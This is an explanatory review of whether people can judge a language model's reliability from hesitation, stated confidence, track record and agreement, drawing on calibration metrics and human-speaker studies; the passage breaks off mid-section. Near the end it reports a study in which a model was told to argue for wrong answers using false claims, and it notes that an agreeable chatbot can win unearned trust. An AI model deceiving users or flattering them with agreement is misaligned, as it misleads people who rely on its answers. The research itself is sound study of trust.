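# Whether Listeners Can Judge a Language Model's Reliability from Track Record, Expertise and Hesitation

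## What makes a cue to reliability informative

A cue to reliability is an observable feature of a speaker or an answer that a listener uses to estimate whether the answer is right. Examples are a doctor's specialty and a witness's long pause before naming a date. People depend on cues because someone who has to ask a question usually cannot easily check the answer.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many such questions, and their users are in the same position. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people without specialist training hard multiple-choice questions with a model's answer and explanation, then asked for their own answers. When the model was GPT-3.5, participants got 51% right and the model got 52%. Across all the multiple-choice experiments,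 participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Newer models do far better on questions of this kind, so lay readers have even less to add.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, proposed that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for handling the risk of being misinformed. Vigilance in their sense is compatible with trust. They compare it to walking through a crowded street, where people move without fear because everyone pays some attention to where others are going.

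Listeners can be vigilant about the content of a claim or about its source. They judge the content by comparing it with beliefs that the claim brings to mind. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. This check is limited by what the listener already knows. Someone who asks for the birthday of a little-known scientist has no belief that a wrong date would contradict. The less listeners know, the more they have to rely on the source. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, likewise draws on research into reading to argue that readers fall back on the source when the content is beyond their competence.

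According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable source must be competent and benevolent, meaning that it has the information and intends to share it honestly. A source can meet one condition without the other. For example, a dealer may know a great deal about Japanese prints but still deserve less trust when selling one. Most cues bear mainly on one condition. A sales commission bears on honesty, and a record of right answers bears on competence. Hesitation bears more narrowly on whether the speaker knows this particular thing.

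### When a cue carries information

A cue is informative if it occurs at different rates on right and wrong answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Take a speaker who is right 80% of the time, and who hesitates on 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. When this speaker hesitates, the chance that the answer is right is

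$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{hesitation}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.16}{0.28} \approx 0.57$$

For example, a model might give 100 answers, of which 80 are right (16 hesitant and 64 fluent) and 20 are wrong (12 hesitant and 8 fluent). Of the 28 hesitant answers, 16 are right (57%), compared with 64 of the 72 fluent ones (89%). Hesitation therefore gives a listener reason for caution, but a hesitant answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. Fluency does not guarantee that an answer is right, since 8 of the 20 errors are fluent.

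Hesitation is informative here because this speaker hesitates three times as often on wrong answers as on right ones. If the speaker hesitated on 30% of both, the chance of a right answer would be 80% with or without hesitation, and the listener would learn nothing from hearing the speaker hesitate. The chance also depends on how often the speaker is right overall. For a speaker with the same habits who is right only half the time, hesitation lowers the chance of a right answer to 25% and fluency raises it to 67%.

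A cue can fail a listener in two ways. It may not vary with the speaker's accuracy, in which case no skill in reading it will help and the remedy is to change the speaker. Or it may vary with accuracy, but the listener ignores it, gives it too much weight or reads it backwards. The remedy then is to change the listener, or what the listener gets to see.

Some evidence suggests that people can weigh cues roughly as Bayes' rule requires. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes a mathematical model of an ideal listener and two experiments with 626 and 555 participants. In one scenario, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommends a credit card and stands to earn a referral bonus of between $0 and $1,000. Participants trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when the adviser cared about them.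 When adviser and listener shared the pay-off, incentives increased trust, which the model predicts but a simple rule of distrusting paid advice does not. In the first experiment, average ratings over the 16 combinations of adviser and bonus correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the scenario. The fit is close, but the researchers tuned three parameters to the data. Participants were also told the size of the bonus, which is easier than having to discover how often a speaker hesitates when wrong.

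### Why human cues can be informative

One reason hesitation might be more common on wrong answers is that people talk in real time and often begin a sentence before they have all of it ready. *Production preferences cannot be understood without reference to communication* notes that when the next words are not yet available, speakers stretch a word or insert "uh" or "um". This will happen more often to a speaker who is searching for a half-remembered fact than to one who knows it well. For instance, in an experiment reported in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody* (Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn, 2026), 40 people recalled foreign vocabulary aloud, and their correct answers started sooner than their wrong ones.

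Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, point out that the vocal marks of doubt, such as a rising pitch at the end of a word, resemble those of mental effort. They think these marks are probably natural signs of effort rather than a convention that speakers learn. Such signs appear whether or not the speaker wants to share the doubt, although Goupil and colleagues add that speakers can also fake ease.

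Some hesitations have a different origin. A speaker who only needed time could stay silent, so there must be a further reason for saying "um". *Speaker-Versus Listener-Oriented Disfluency* summarises the account of the psychologists Clark and Fox Tree, in which speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay to listeners and "um" to announce a longer one. *Disfluencies in Public and Private Speech* also reviews work in which hesitations help speakers coordinate with their listeners. Speakers hesitate in this way when giving right answers too. In the worked example, this raises the 20% towards the 60% and weakens the cue.

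The other reason is social: unjustified confidence costs a speaker reputation. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first and then lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged was more resilient. (A hedge is wording that marks doubt, such as "I think" or "probably".)

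A penalty for confident wrong answers makes confidence informative. Suppose that a speaker gains one point of standing for a confident right answer and loses nine for a confident wrong one, while saying "I don't know" leaves their standing unchanged. If the probability of being right is $p$, a confident answer gains $p - 9(1-p)$ points on average, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than 0.9. More generally, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes confidence worthwhile only above a probability of $t$. A speaker who responds to the penalty will sound confident more often on right answers than on wrong ones, as an informative cue requires.

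The mechanism works only if someone discovers the error and remembers who made it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that some people deliberately make fluent, confident statements without supporting evidence, and can profit from it.

Both reasons need to be re-examined for a language model. Written output has no speech for doubt to disrupt, and the model has no friends or clients to lose. Kubsch argues that human confidence is informative because it is tied to reputation, and that training a model towards what readers like removes this tie but keeps the confident manner. This argument is theoretical and may go too far, since a company that sells a model does have a reputation and could penalise confident errors during training. People could also, in principle, count how often a model's past answers were right.

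Most tests of language models, however, do not penalize wrong answers, which is why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed the scoring rule above in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer carries no penalty, the threshold $t$ is zero and guessing always scores at least as well as saying "I don't know". They write that people learn the value of expressing uncertainty outside school, "in the school of hard knocks", whereas models are always taking exams.

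### How a language model produces an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The name DEEPSEEK, for example, may break into D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

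A language model's doubt, if the word applies, is probability spread over several competing tokens. A chatbot's user normally sees only the token that the software picked, and a token with a probability of 20% looks the same on the screen as one with a probability of 99%. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March, if it put the month first), 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. Each answer was as specific as a correct one would have been, and the uncertainty showed only when the answers were compared.

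In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Developers then train it to be one, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores often come from human preferences, so this second stage, called post-training, can change how confident the model sounds without changing what it gets right. Ulmer and colleagues report a finding that the automatic scorers used in post-training gave hedged statements negative scores.

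A reasoning model generates intermediate text, called its reasoning trace, before the final answer, using the same token-by-token loop. This can make a large difference to the results. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter in its trace and reached the correct answer, 1. The trace also gives the user possible cues that an immediate answer lacks, including a wait of variable length and some visible working.

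### Calibration and discrimination

To test any of these cues, researchers need to measure how well confidence predicts whether an answer is right. Confidence here is a number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer, which can come from the model, for instance from its token probabilities, or from a person who estimates how likely the answer is to be right.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Of all the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right, just as it should rain on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

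$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfect score is 0. Discrimination is a different property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Its measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $N_r$ right answers, $N_w$ wrong ones, and ties counting as half,

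$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_r N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w}\Bigl[I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(C_i = C_j)\Bigr]$$

where $C_i$ is the confidence of a right answer, $C_j$ that of a wrong one, and $I$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The speaker in the worked example can show how the two come apart. Imagine three people listening to the same hundred answers.

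| Listener | Confidence after hesitation | Confidence after fluency | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 57% | 89% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Ignores hesitation | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overreacts to both | 20% | 99% | 0.18 | 0.70 |

The listener who ignores hesitation is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers are right, but can't tell which ones to double-check. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer can likewise look well calibrated while giving no hint of where the errors are. The listener who overreacts to hesitation has confidence that is off by 37 points after hesitation and 10 after fluency, but ranks the answers as well as the cue allows. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern in several open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families, whose confidence separated right from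 wrong answers well but had a high expected calibration error (ECE).

Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. The overreacting listener only needs to learn that "20%" should be 57% and "99%" should be 89%, but relabelling can't help the listener who says 80% every time. A common fix for models is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single fitted number before turning them into probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return a decision with a confidence attached, found that temperature scaling fixed overall calibration in one family of models, but that calibration could still be poor on particular topics. One of these models had an ECE of 0.045 across all its Portuguese test items and 0.312 on those about dates and times, so the overall figure would have misled a user who asked mainly about dates.

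Both measures apply to people as well as to models, so they can show how much information is lost on the way to the user. Steyvers and colleagues found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78 for three models' token-based confidence. When participants saw only the models' ordinary written explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right, their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above guessing. Some of the information in the models that distinguished right answers from wrong ones therefore did not reach the readers, but the gap alone does not show whether the explanations lacked it or the readers missed it.

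## How listeners read hesitation and confidence in human speakers

People often sense that they know something before they can recall it. Psychologists call this sense the feeling of knowing, and usually measure it by asking people how sure they are that they would recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The feeling of another's knowing is a listener's estimate of what someone else knows, based on how that person responds. For example, a teacher who hears a pupil hesitate may guess that the pupil nearly has the answer, and wait a little longer.

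### What speakers display

In 1993, the psychologists Smith and Clark asked people 40 factual questions in a conversational setting, then had them rate their feeling of knowing for each question and take a multiple-choice test. *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues, 2003) reports that people took longer to answer when their feeling of knowing was weaker. They also more often ended on a rising pitch, made a face-saving comment or used a filled pause such as "uh" or "um". But when people gave no answer, they said "I don't know" faster if their feeling of knowing was weaker.

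Swerts and colleagues suggest that both patterns come from searching memory. Someone who has never learned the capital of Switzerland can say so at once, but someone who half-remembers it will search for a while before giving up. A long delay is therefore associated with doubt when the speaker gives an answer, and with partial knowledge when the speaker gives none.

They found the same reversal when they repeated the study with 20 Dutch speakers, who gave 704 answers and 96 non-answers. The table shows the speakers' average feeling of knowing, on a scale from 1 to 7.

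| Response | No delay | Delay | No filled pause | Filled pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Non-answer | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

### What listeners make of a hesitation

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners notice hesitation and intonation when judging what a speaker knows. Their first experiment repeated Smith and Clark's study and recorded speakers' responses. In the second, listeners heard the recordings and rated the speakers' knowledge. They rated it lower when an answer ended on a rising pitch or came after a long delay, and higher when a non-answer came after a long delay.

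The second experiment could not isolate the effect of delay because natural recordings differ in many ways at once. A slow speaker may also mumble, for instance. For the third experiment, Brennan and Williams edited responses electronically so that each began after either one second or five. Listeners rated answers lower after five seconds than after one, and rated non-answers higher. A filled pause also lowered the ratings of answers and raised those of non-answers, compared with a silent pause. Listeners therefore seem to interpret hesitation as a sign that the speaker is searching for an answer, rather than simply as ignorance, and this interpretation is roughly correct.

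"Um" and "uh" had the same effect on these listeners' ratings of what the speaker knew. Speakers may still use "um" to signal a longer delay than "uh", as Clark and Fox Tree proposed.

For their experiments, Swerts and colleagues chose 60 responses, half from questions on which the speaker had a strong feeling of knowing and half from questions on which it was weak. They asked 120 students to rate the speakers' certainty or knowledge from 1 to 7. For answers, the average rating was 5.2 when the speaker's feeling was strong and 2.6 when it was weak. For non-answers, the averages were 4.4 and 2.7, so listeners could still tell the two apart, but less well. The gap was wider with sound alone (2.2 points) than with silent video (1.5 points), and widest with both (2.7 points). These figures probably overstate listeners' ability, because the researchers picked responses from the top and bottom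 of each speaker's range, whereas many responses in ordinary conversation fall in between.

Hand gestures seem to matter less to listeners than fluency does. In two experiments, Ozer, Eskenazi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, showed people videos of speakers giving directions. Disfluencies (hesitations, repetitions or corrections) lowered ratings of the speaker's knowledge, while gestures had no significant effect. Dolan (2025), in *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies*, reports that the first experiment used 42 participants and natural recordings, and the second used 43 participants and an actress who performed scripted hesitations and gestures. The clips lasted only two or three sentences, which may be too short for gestures to create an impression.

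Those listeners may have overlooked a useful cue. In *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025) filmed 50 people thinking aloud about 40 multiple-choice questions. Participants were more confident in their choice when they gestured more, and less confident when their speech was more disfluent. Both effects were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in disfluency rate was associated with a drop of only 0.08 points on a four-point confidence scale.

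### Whether hesitation predicts mistakes

How sure speakers feel is only a partial guide to whether they are right. In the Dutch study, the average feeling of knowing was 6.6 for right answers and 5.3 for wrong ones, so speakers who gave a wrong answer were still fairly sure that they would recognise the right one. Even a listener who could read this feeling perfectly would miss many errors.

Yılmaz and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy were less closely related, since neither disfluencies nor gestures predicted whether a participant chose the right answer. However, their measure of disfluency was very broad. It included every silence longer than a fifth of a second, and about 96% of responses contained at least one disfluency. Most of these hesitations probably had more to do with the effort of thinking aloud than with the answer.

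Longer pauses seem to be more informative. Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019), in *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, showed 22 students a one-minute film of a staged stabbing and then interviewed them about it. The researchers analysed 378 statements, of which 275 were correct. They counted pauses longer than two seconds, filled pauses and other "non-word" sounds, filler words such as "well", and hedges. In a model fitted to pauses alone, a statement with no long pause had about an 83% chance of being correct, compared with about 65% for a statement with one. Hedges also predicted errors, and both cues still improved predictions when the model included the witness's own confidence rating. The sample was small, though, and the interviews immediately followed the film. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* extends the result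 to a second interview a couple of weeks later.

Filled pauses were a much weaker indicator of accuracy. Gustafsson and colleagues found no reliable link between sounds such as "uh" and accuracy, and in the later study these sounds were more common in correct responses. Two earlier studies, including Smith and Clark's, had found them more common in incorrect responses, so the evidence is mixed. Brennan and Williams's listeners still marked answers down more when a pause contained a filler than when it was silent. If the eyewitness results are typical, fillers influence listeners' judgments despite carrying little information about accuracy.

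In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) tested how well observers can judge what a person knows, rather than how sure the person feels. They asked 106 people general information questions. Each person then predicted which of their missed questions they would get right on a multiple-choice test. An observer who had watched the person try to answer also predicted this, as did a judge who knew almost nothing about the person. The observers predicted more accurately than the judges but less accurately than the people themselves. Watching someone fail to answer therefore gives an observer some information about what that person knows, but not all the information the person has.

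Some of the observers' advantage may have come from cues other than hesitation. Their predictions were related to how long people took before giving up, but also to whether people gave a wrong answer or none, and to how plausible a wrong answer was. Plausibility depends on content, so an observer who knows the subject can judge it better than one who doesn't.

Cues such as pauses and hedges seem to help people less in eyewitness cases. Gustafsson and colleagues cite several studies in which people struggled greatly to judge whether other people's memories were accurate. They suggest training police officers and jurors to look for pauses and hedges in written transcripts, which would be easier than spotting them during an interview. Earlier attempts at such instruction only modestly supported the idea.

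### Why people believe confident speakers

Speakers also state their confidence in words. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, cite earlier research showing that listeners consistently rank "positive" and "certain" as more confident than "sure", followed by "think" and then "suppose". Listeners tend to treat a speaker's confidence as evidence that the speaker is right, a tendency called the confidence heuristic. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, review evidence that adults learn more from confident people, tend to vote for confident candidates and trust confident witnesses more in mock trials. Even two-year-olds prefer to imitate people who look confident.

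The heuristic is useful only if speakers risk something by sounding certain. According to the commitment account, which Vullioud and colleagues put forward in 2017, they risk their credibility. A confident speaker commits to the truth of a claim and invites the listener to rely on it, and loses more credibility than a hesitant speaker if the claim turns out to be false. People who know this should speak confidently only when they have good grounds, which gives listeners a reason to believe them. Both sides benefit, because others accept what the speakers say and listeners hear fewer falsehoods.

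As in the previous section's scoring example, confidence is informative only if confident errors carry a larger penalty than hedged ones. The account therefore depends on whether listeners impose that larger penalty.

Tenney and colleagues tested how listeners judge confident and hesitant speakers in a series of studies from 2007 onwards. Birch and colleagues describe one in which two witnesses say they know who hit a ball through a window, but name different boys. Both also say they know it was sunny. One says she knows the ball was red, while the other thinks maybe it was blue. At first, adults and children aged five and six tended to believe the witness who was confident about everything. The researchers then revealed that it had been sunny but the ball was white, so each witness had been right once and wrong once. Adults switched to the witness who had hedged her mistake, whereas the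 children stayed with the confident one.

Adults thus noticed whether each witness's confidence matched their accuracy, not just how often each witness was right. To do this, they had to learn the true colour of the ball and have attention to spare. In a follow-up experiment, adults under cognitive load (doing other mental work at the same time) preferred the more confident witness, as the children had. Busy people may therefore rely on confidence even when they have the information to judge better.

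Listeners also consider whether the speaker had good reason to be confident. Pozzi and Mazzarella give the example of an eyewitness who has strong evidence but confidently identifies the wrong car passenger, not knowing that the passenger has an identical twin. Another witness saw only the back of the passenger's head but guesses correctly. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who turned out to be wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in one who turned out to be right. Considering evidence makes the penalty fairer but harder to apply, because listeners have to know what the speaker's evidence was, and speakers often leave it out.

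Children learn to distrust unjustified confidence before they learn to value justified hesitation. Birch and colleagues ran three experiments with 662 children aged three to twelve. In the first, children watched two women say which animal was pictured inside each of four closed boxes. One was always certain ("It's a rabbit for sure!") and the other always hesitated. Some children saw a version in which both women had looked inside the boxes, which justified the confidence. Others saw a version in which neither had looked, which justified the hesitation. The researchers then asked the children which woman they would rather learn from and which was smarter.

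The other two experiments tested confidence and hesitation separately. When both women were confident but only one had looked, children from about the age of four preferred the one who had. When both women hesitated, even seven- and eight-year-olds did not prefer the one who had a reason to. Children may have found hesitation harder to judge because someone who hesitates after looking into a box is behaving oddly but not falsely claiming to know something, whereas someone who claims to know what is in a closed box is making an obvious mistake. The experiments did not test this explanation.

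### Whether hedging protects a reputation

If a confident error damages a speaker's reputation more than a hedged one, hedging should help protect that reputation. McCready proposed in 2015 that this is one function of hedges, so that a speaker who says "I suspect" can pass on uncertain information and keep the listener's trust if it proves wrong. Collins and Hahn (2019) tested the proposal in six experiments in *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*.

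In the first four experiments, participants read about a source, such as a clinical nurse, and rated the source's reliability from 0 to 10. They then read an unlikely claim from the same source, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and rated the source again. Some participants saw the bare claim, while others saw it with "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think" in front. Ratings fell in both groups, and the hedge made no reliable difference. Participants did notice the hedge, because in one experiment they rated the strength of the hedged claims at 4.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.7 for the bare ones.

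The last two experiments used new materials and a scale from 0 to 100, and each wording had its own group of participants. In the sixth experiment, participants who saw a claim also learned that it was wrong. The average reliability ratings were as follows.

| What participants read | Truth unknown | Claim proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the source only | 74 | 77 |
| Bare claim | 51 | 25 |
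| "I suspect that..." | 49 | 22 |
| "I might be wrong, but I think..." | 49 | 30 |

The source lost about 50 points after an error, and the longer hedge reduced that loss by at most five points. Even this reduction is uncertain, because the ranges of plausible values for 25 and 30 overlap. Listeners therefore penalized a confident error at most slightly more than a hedged one. A speaker facing listeners like these would have little reason to hedge, which is a problem for the commitment account.

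The result also seems to conflict with the witness experiment, in which a hedged mistake did less damage than a confident one, and with the work that Ulmer and colleagues review, in which trust in hedging speakers was more resilient. Differences in design could explain this. Tenney's participants compared two witnesses side by side and could see that one of them was confident when right and hesitant when wrong. Collins and Hahn's participants saw only one claim from each source, so they couldn't tell whether the source hedged selectively or hedged everything. Many of the claims were also ones that a competent source should not have made even with a hedge. For example, a nurse who says she suspects that valium cures coughs still shows a gap in her knowledge.

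If this explanation is right, a hedge makes a speaker more credible only to listeners who can compare it with the speaker's other statements and learn which were true. A single hedge from a stranger, even an honest one, would do little for the stranger's reputation.

### When a speaker's manner misleads

People hesitate for many reasons besides doubt about the answer. English speakers produce about six disfluencies per hundred words, and more before rare words and on unfamiliar topics, according to research that Yılmaz and colleagues review. A person may also pause before a long foreign name that they know well.

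Trebon (2022) cites several studies in which less proficient speakers of a second language paused longer and more often than proficient ones. *The Sound of Learning*, a student thesis on how people sound when they recall what they have learned, found that the melody, speed and loudness of speech revealed more about performance in a person's native language than in their second.

The worked example in the previous section shows how large the resulting mistake can be. That speaker was right 80% of the time and hesitated on 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so a hesitant answer had a 57% chance of being right. A second speaker who knows just as much but is speaking a foreign language might hesitate on 50% of right answers and the same 60% of wrong ones. Their hesitant answers would be right 77% of the time, and a listener who applied the first speaker's figures would underrate those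 answers by 20 percentage points. Nerves would have the same effect if they made someone hesitate over answers they knew.

Practice causes the opposite error. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay (1993), who showed people possible answers to general knowledge questions before testing them. People later gave those answers faster and more confidently, whether they were right or wrong. Someone who has told the same false story many times may likewise tell it without a pause. If a practised speaker is right 80% of the time and hesitates on only 5% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a fluent answer has an 81% chance of being right, rather than the 89% in the original example. Some people are also overconfident across many situations, as Birch and colleagues point out, so their confidence on any one question means less.

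Listeners can partly correct for how they interpret hesitation if they know its cause. *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency* (Barr and Seyfeddinipur, 2009) describes an experiment by Arnold and colleagues in which listeners heard someone hesitate while naming one of several objects. Listeners normally expected the speaker to mean an unusual shape, which is hard to describe, rather than something like an apple. When the researchers told them the speaker had a disorder that made everyday objects hard to recognise, they stopped expecting the unusual shape.

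Barr and Seyfeddinipur's own experiment shows that listeners can make such adjustments quickly. They tracked the mouse movements of 92 students who heard a speaker describe one of two abstract images. The students moved the mouse towards an image the speaker had not described before more after an "um" than after a cough or a sniffle. The effect depended on what was new to the speaker, even when the student had already heard another speaker describe one of the images. These experiments concern which object a speaker means, not whether a claim is true, so they show only that listeners can take account of who is speaking when they interpret a hesitation.

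To judge from a speaker's hesitation whether a factual answer is right, a listener needs to know how that speaker sounds when right and when wrong. Friends and colleagues can learn this over time if they find out which answers were right. A listener who has just met the speaker has to assume that the speaker hesitates about as much as other people do, and for the same reasons.

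## Whether people learn a model's accuracy from its track record

A listener who can't interpret a speaker's hesitations can still count how often the speaker is right. This also works for a language model, because the speaker doesn't need a voice or a reputation to lose. But the listener has to find out which answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to notice.

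### Judging a source by outcomes or by expectations

*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) distinguishes two ways of estimating a source's accuracy. In outcome-based updating, the listener compares the source's claims with what turned out to be true. For example, the makers of a pregnancy test try it on many women and later record who was pregnant. In expectation-based updating, the listener compares the claims with what they already believe, and trusts the source more or less depending on how right the claims sound.

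People never find out whether many claims were true. A court, for example, usually hears a witness speak about one event and has no separate way to learn what happened. People then seem to judge the source using their own expectations. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people spontaneously changed their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was.

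Collins and colleagues describe a simple model of this, which the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann published in 2003. A reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin. Let $r$ be the listener's probability that the source is reliable, and $h$ their probability, before hearing the source, that the claim is true. Once the source has asserted the claim, Bayes' rule gives

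$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{r h}{r h + (1-r)/2}$$

Suppose that $r$ is 80% and that the listener mistakenly gives the truth only a 10% chance. If the source asserts the truth, the listener's trust in it falls from 80% to 44%. If the source had repeated the listener's mistake, trust would have risen to 88%. Each update follows Bayes' rule, but the listener ends up with twice as much trust in a source that repeats the mistake as in one that corrects it, and will give more weight to the next claim from the source that repeated it.

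Expectation-based updating therefore works better for people whose beliefs are mostly right. In simulations with *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, a computer model of such listeners, the strategy likewise failed systematically under poor conditions but could help when background knowledge was accurate enough. Hahn and colleagues simulated communities of 30 to 90 agents trying to find out whether a single claim was true. Agents who adjusted their trust based on their expectations were about as accurate on average as agents who gave every source the same fixed trust. However, their communities more often split into members who were almost certain the claim was true and others who were almost certain it was false.

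### What people learn about human advisers

Psychologists use judge-adviser experiments to study how people take advice. A participant, the judge, answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final answer. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains that how far the judge moves towards the advice is a measure of trust. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) write in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* that judges tend to give advice less weight than their own opinions, but give more weight to advice from experts and quickly form impressions of an adviser from the quality of the advice.

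People can sometimes judge an adviser's accuracy without ever learning the right answers. Jones and colleagues describe experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people guessed the years of historical events and advisers offered a best guess and a range. If an adviser dates the US constitution to 1450, anyone with a rough idea of the date can tell that the adviser doesn't know it, and if the adviser gives a range from 1100 to 2020, everybody can.

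Advice that is only a choice between two options contains fewer such clues. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) asked 46 people to judge which of two boxes, visible for a sixth of a second, contained more dots. Four computer-generated advisers with recorded human voices then gave their opinions. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. One adviser in each pair was always right when it sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. Over 500 trials, accurate advisers and well-calibrated advisers had more influence in both groups, and feedback made no reliable difference.

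Judges without feedback could have learned this from how often an adviser agreed with them. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and an adviser with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they choose the same one of two options with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also weigh each agreement by their own confidence. Someone who is sure of an answer should count a disagreement heavily against the adviser, but someone who is guessing should not. Judges can even discover this way that an adviser is better than they are, because a good adviser agrees most often with the answers the judges are surest of.

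Agreement is useless when the judge is only guessing. In the formula, $a$ is then 50%, so the agreement rate is 50% however good the adviser is. Chatbot users are in this position when they ask a yes-or-no question about something they know nothing about.

Agreement misleads people when an adviser shares their mistakes. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung included one adviser who agreed with participants about 80% of the time but was right 60% of the time, and another who agreed about 60% of the time but was right 80% of the time. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement, not accuracy, although accurate advisers still had slightly more influence on their answers. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, but participants still favoured advisers who agreed with them. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users could gain unearned trust in the same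 way.

Jaquiery and Yeung tested whom people choose to consult. Across nine experiments with 360 participants, each person got to know two computer-generated advisers and then chose between them. In six of the experiments, the questions were about the dates of twentieth-century events. The table shows how often participants in these six chose the adviser named first.

| Choice of adviser | Without feedback | With feedback |
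|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 49% | 83% |

The figures of 45%, 49% and 52% are statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Feedback thus moved people from preferring advisers who agreed with them to preferring accurate ones. Without feedback, the more accurate adviser was hard to identify. Participants were right only 59% of the time, so an adviser with 80% accuracy agreed with them on 55% of questions, and one with 59% accuracy agreed on 52%. Nobody could reliably detect that gap from 15 questions with each adviser. In a version with dots, participants were right 71% of the time and saw each adviser 60 times, and they chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time without feedback.

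### Language models with good and bad records

Jones and colleagues replaced the adviser with a language model that could argue its case. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they chose whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

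The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" model did so twice and an "unhelpful" model never did. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers mainly measured how often participants chose the model's answer at the end of this conversation.

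The four experiments differed as follows:

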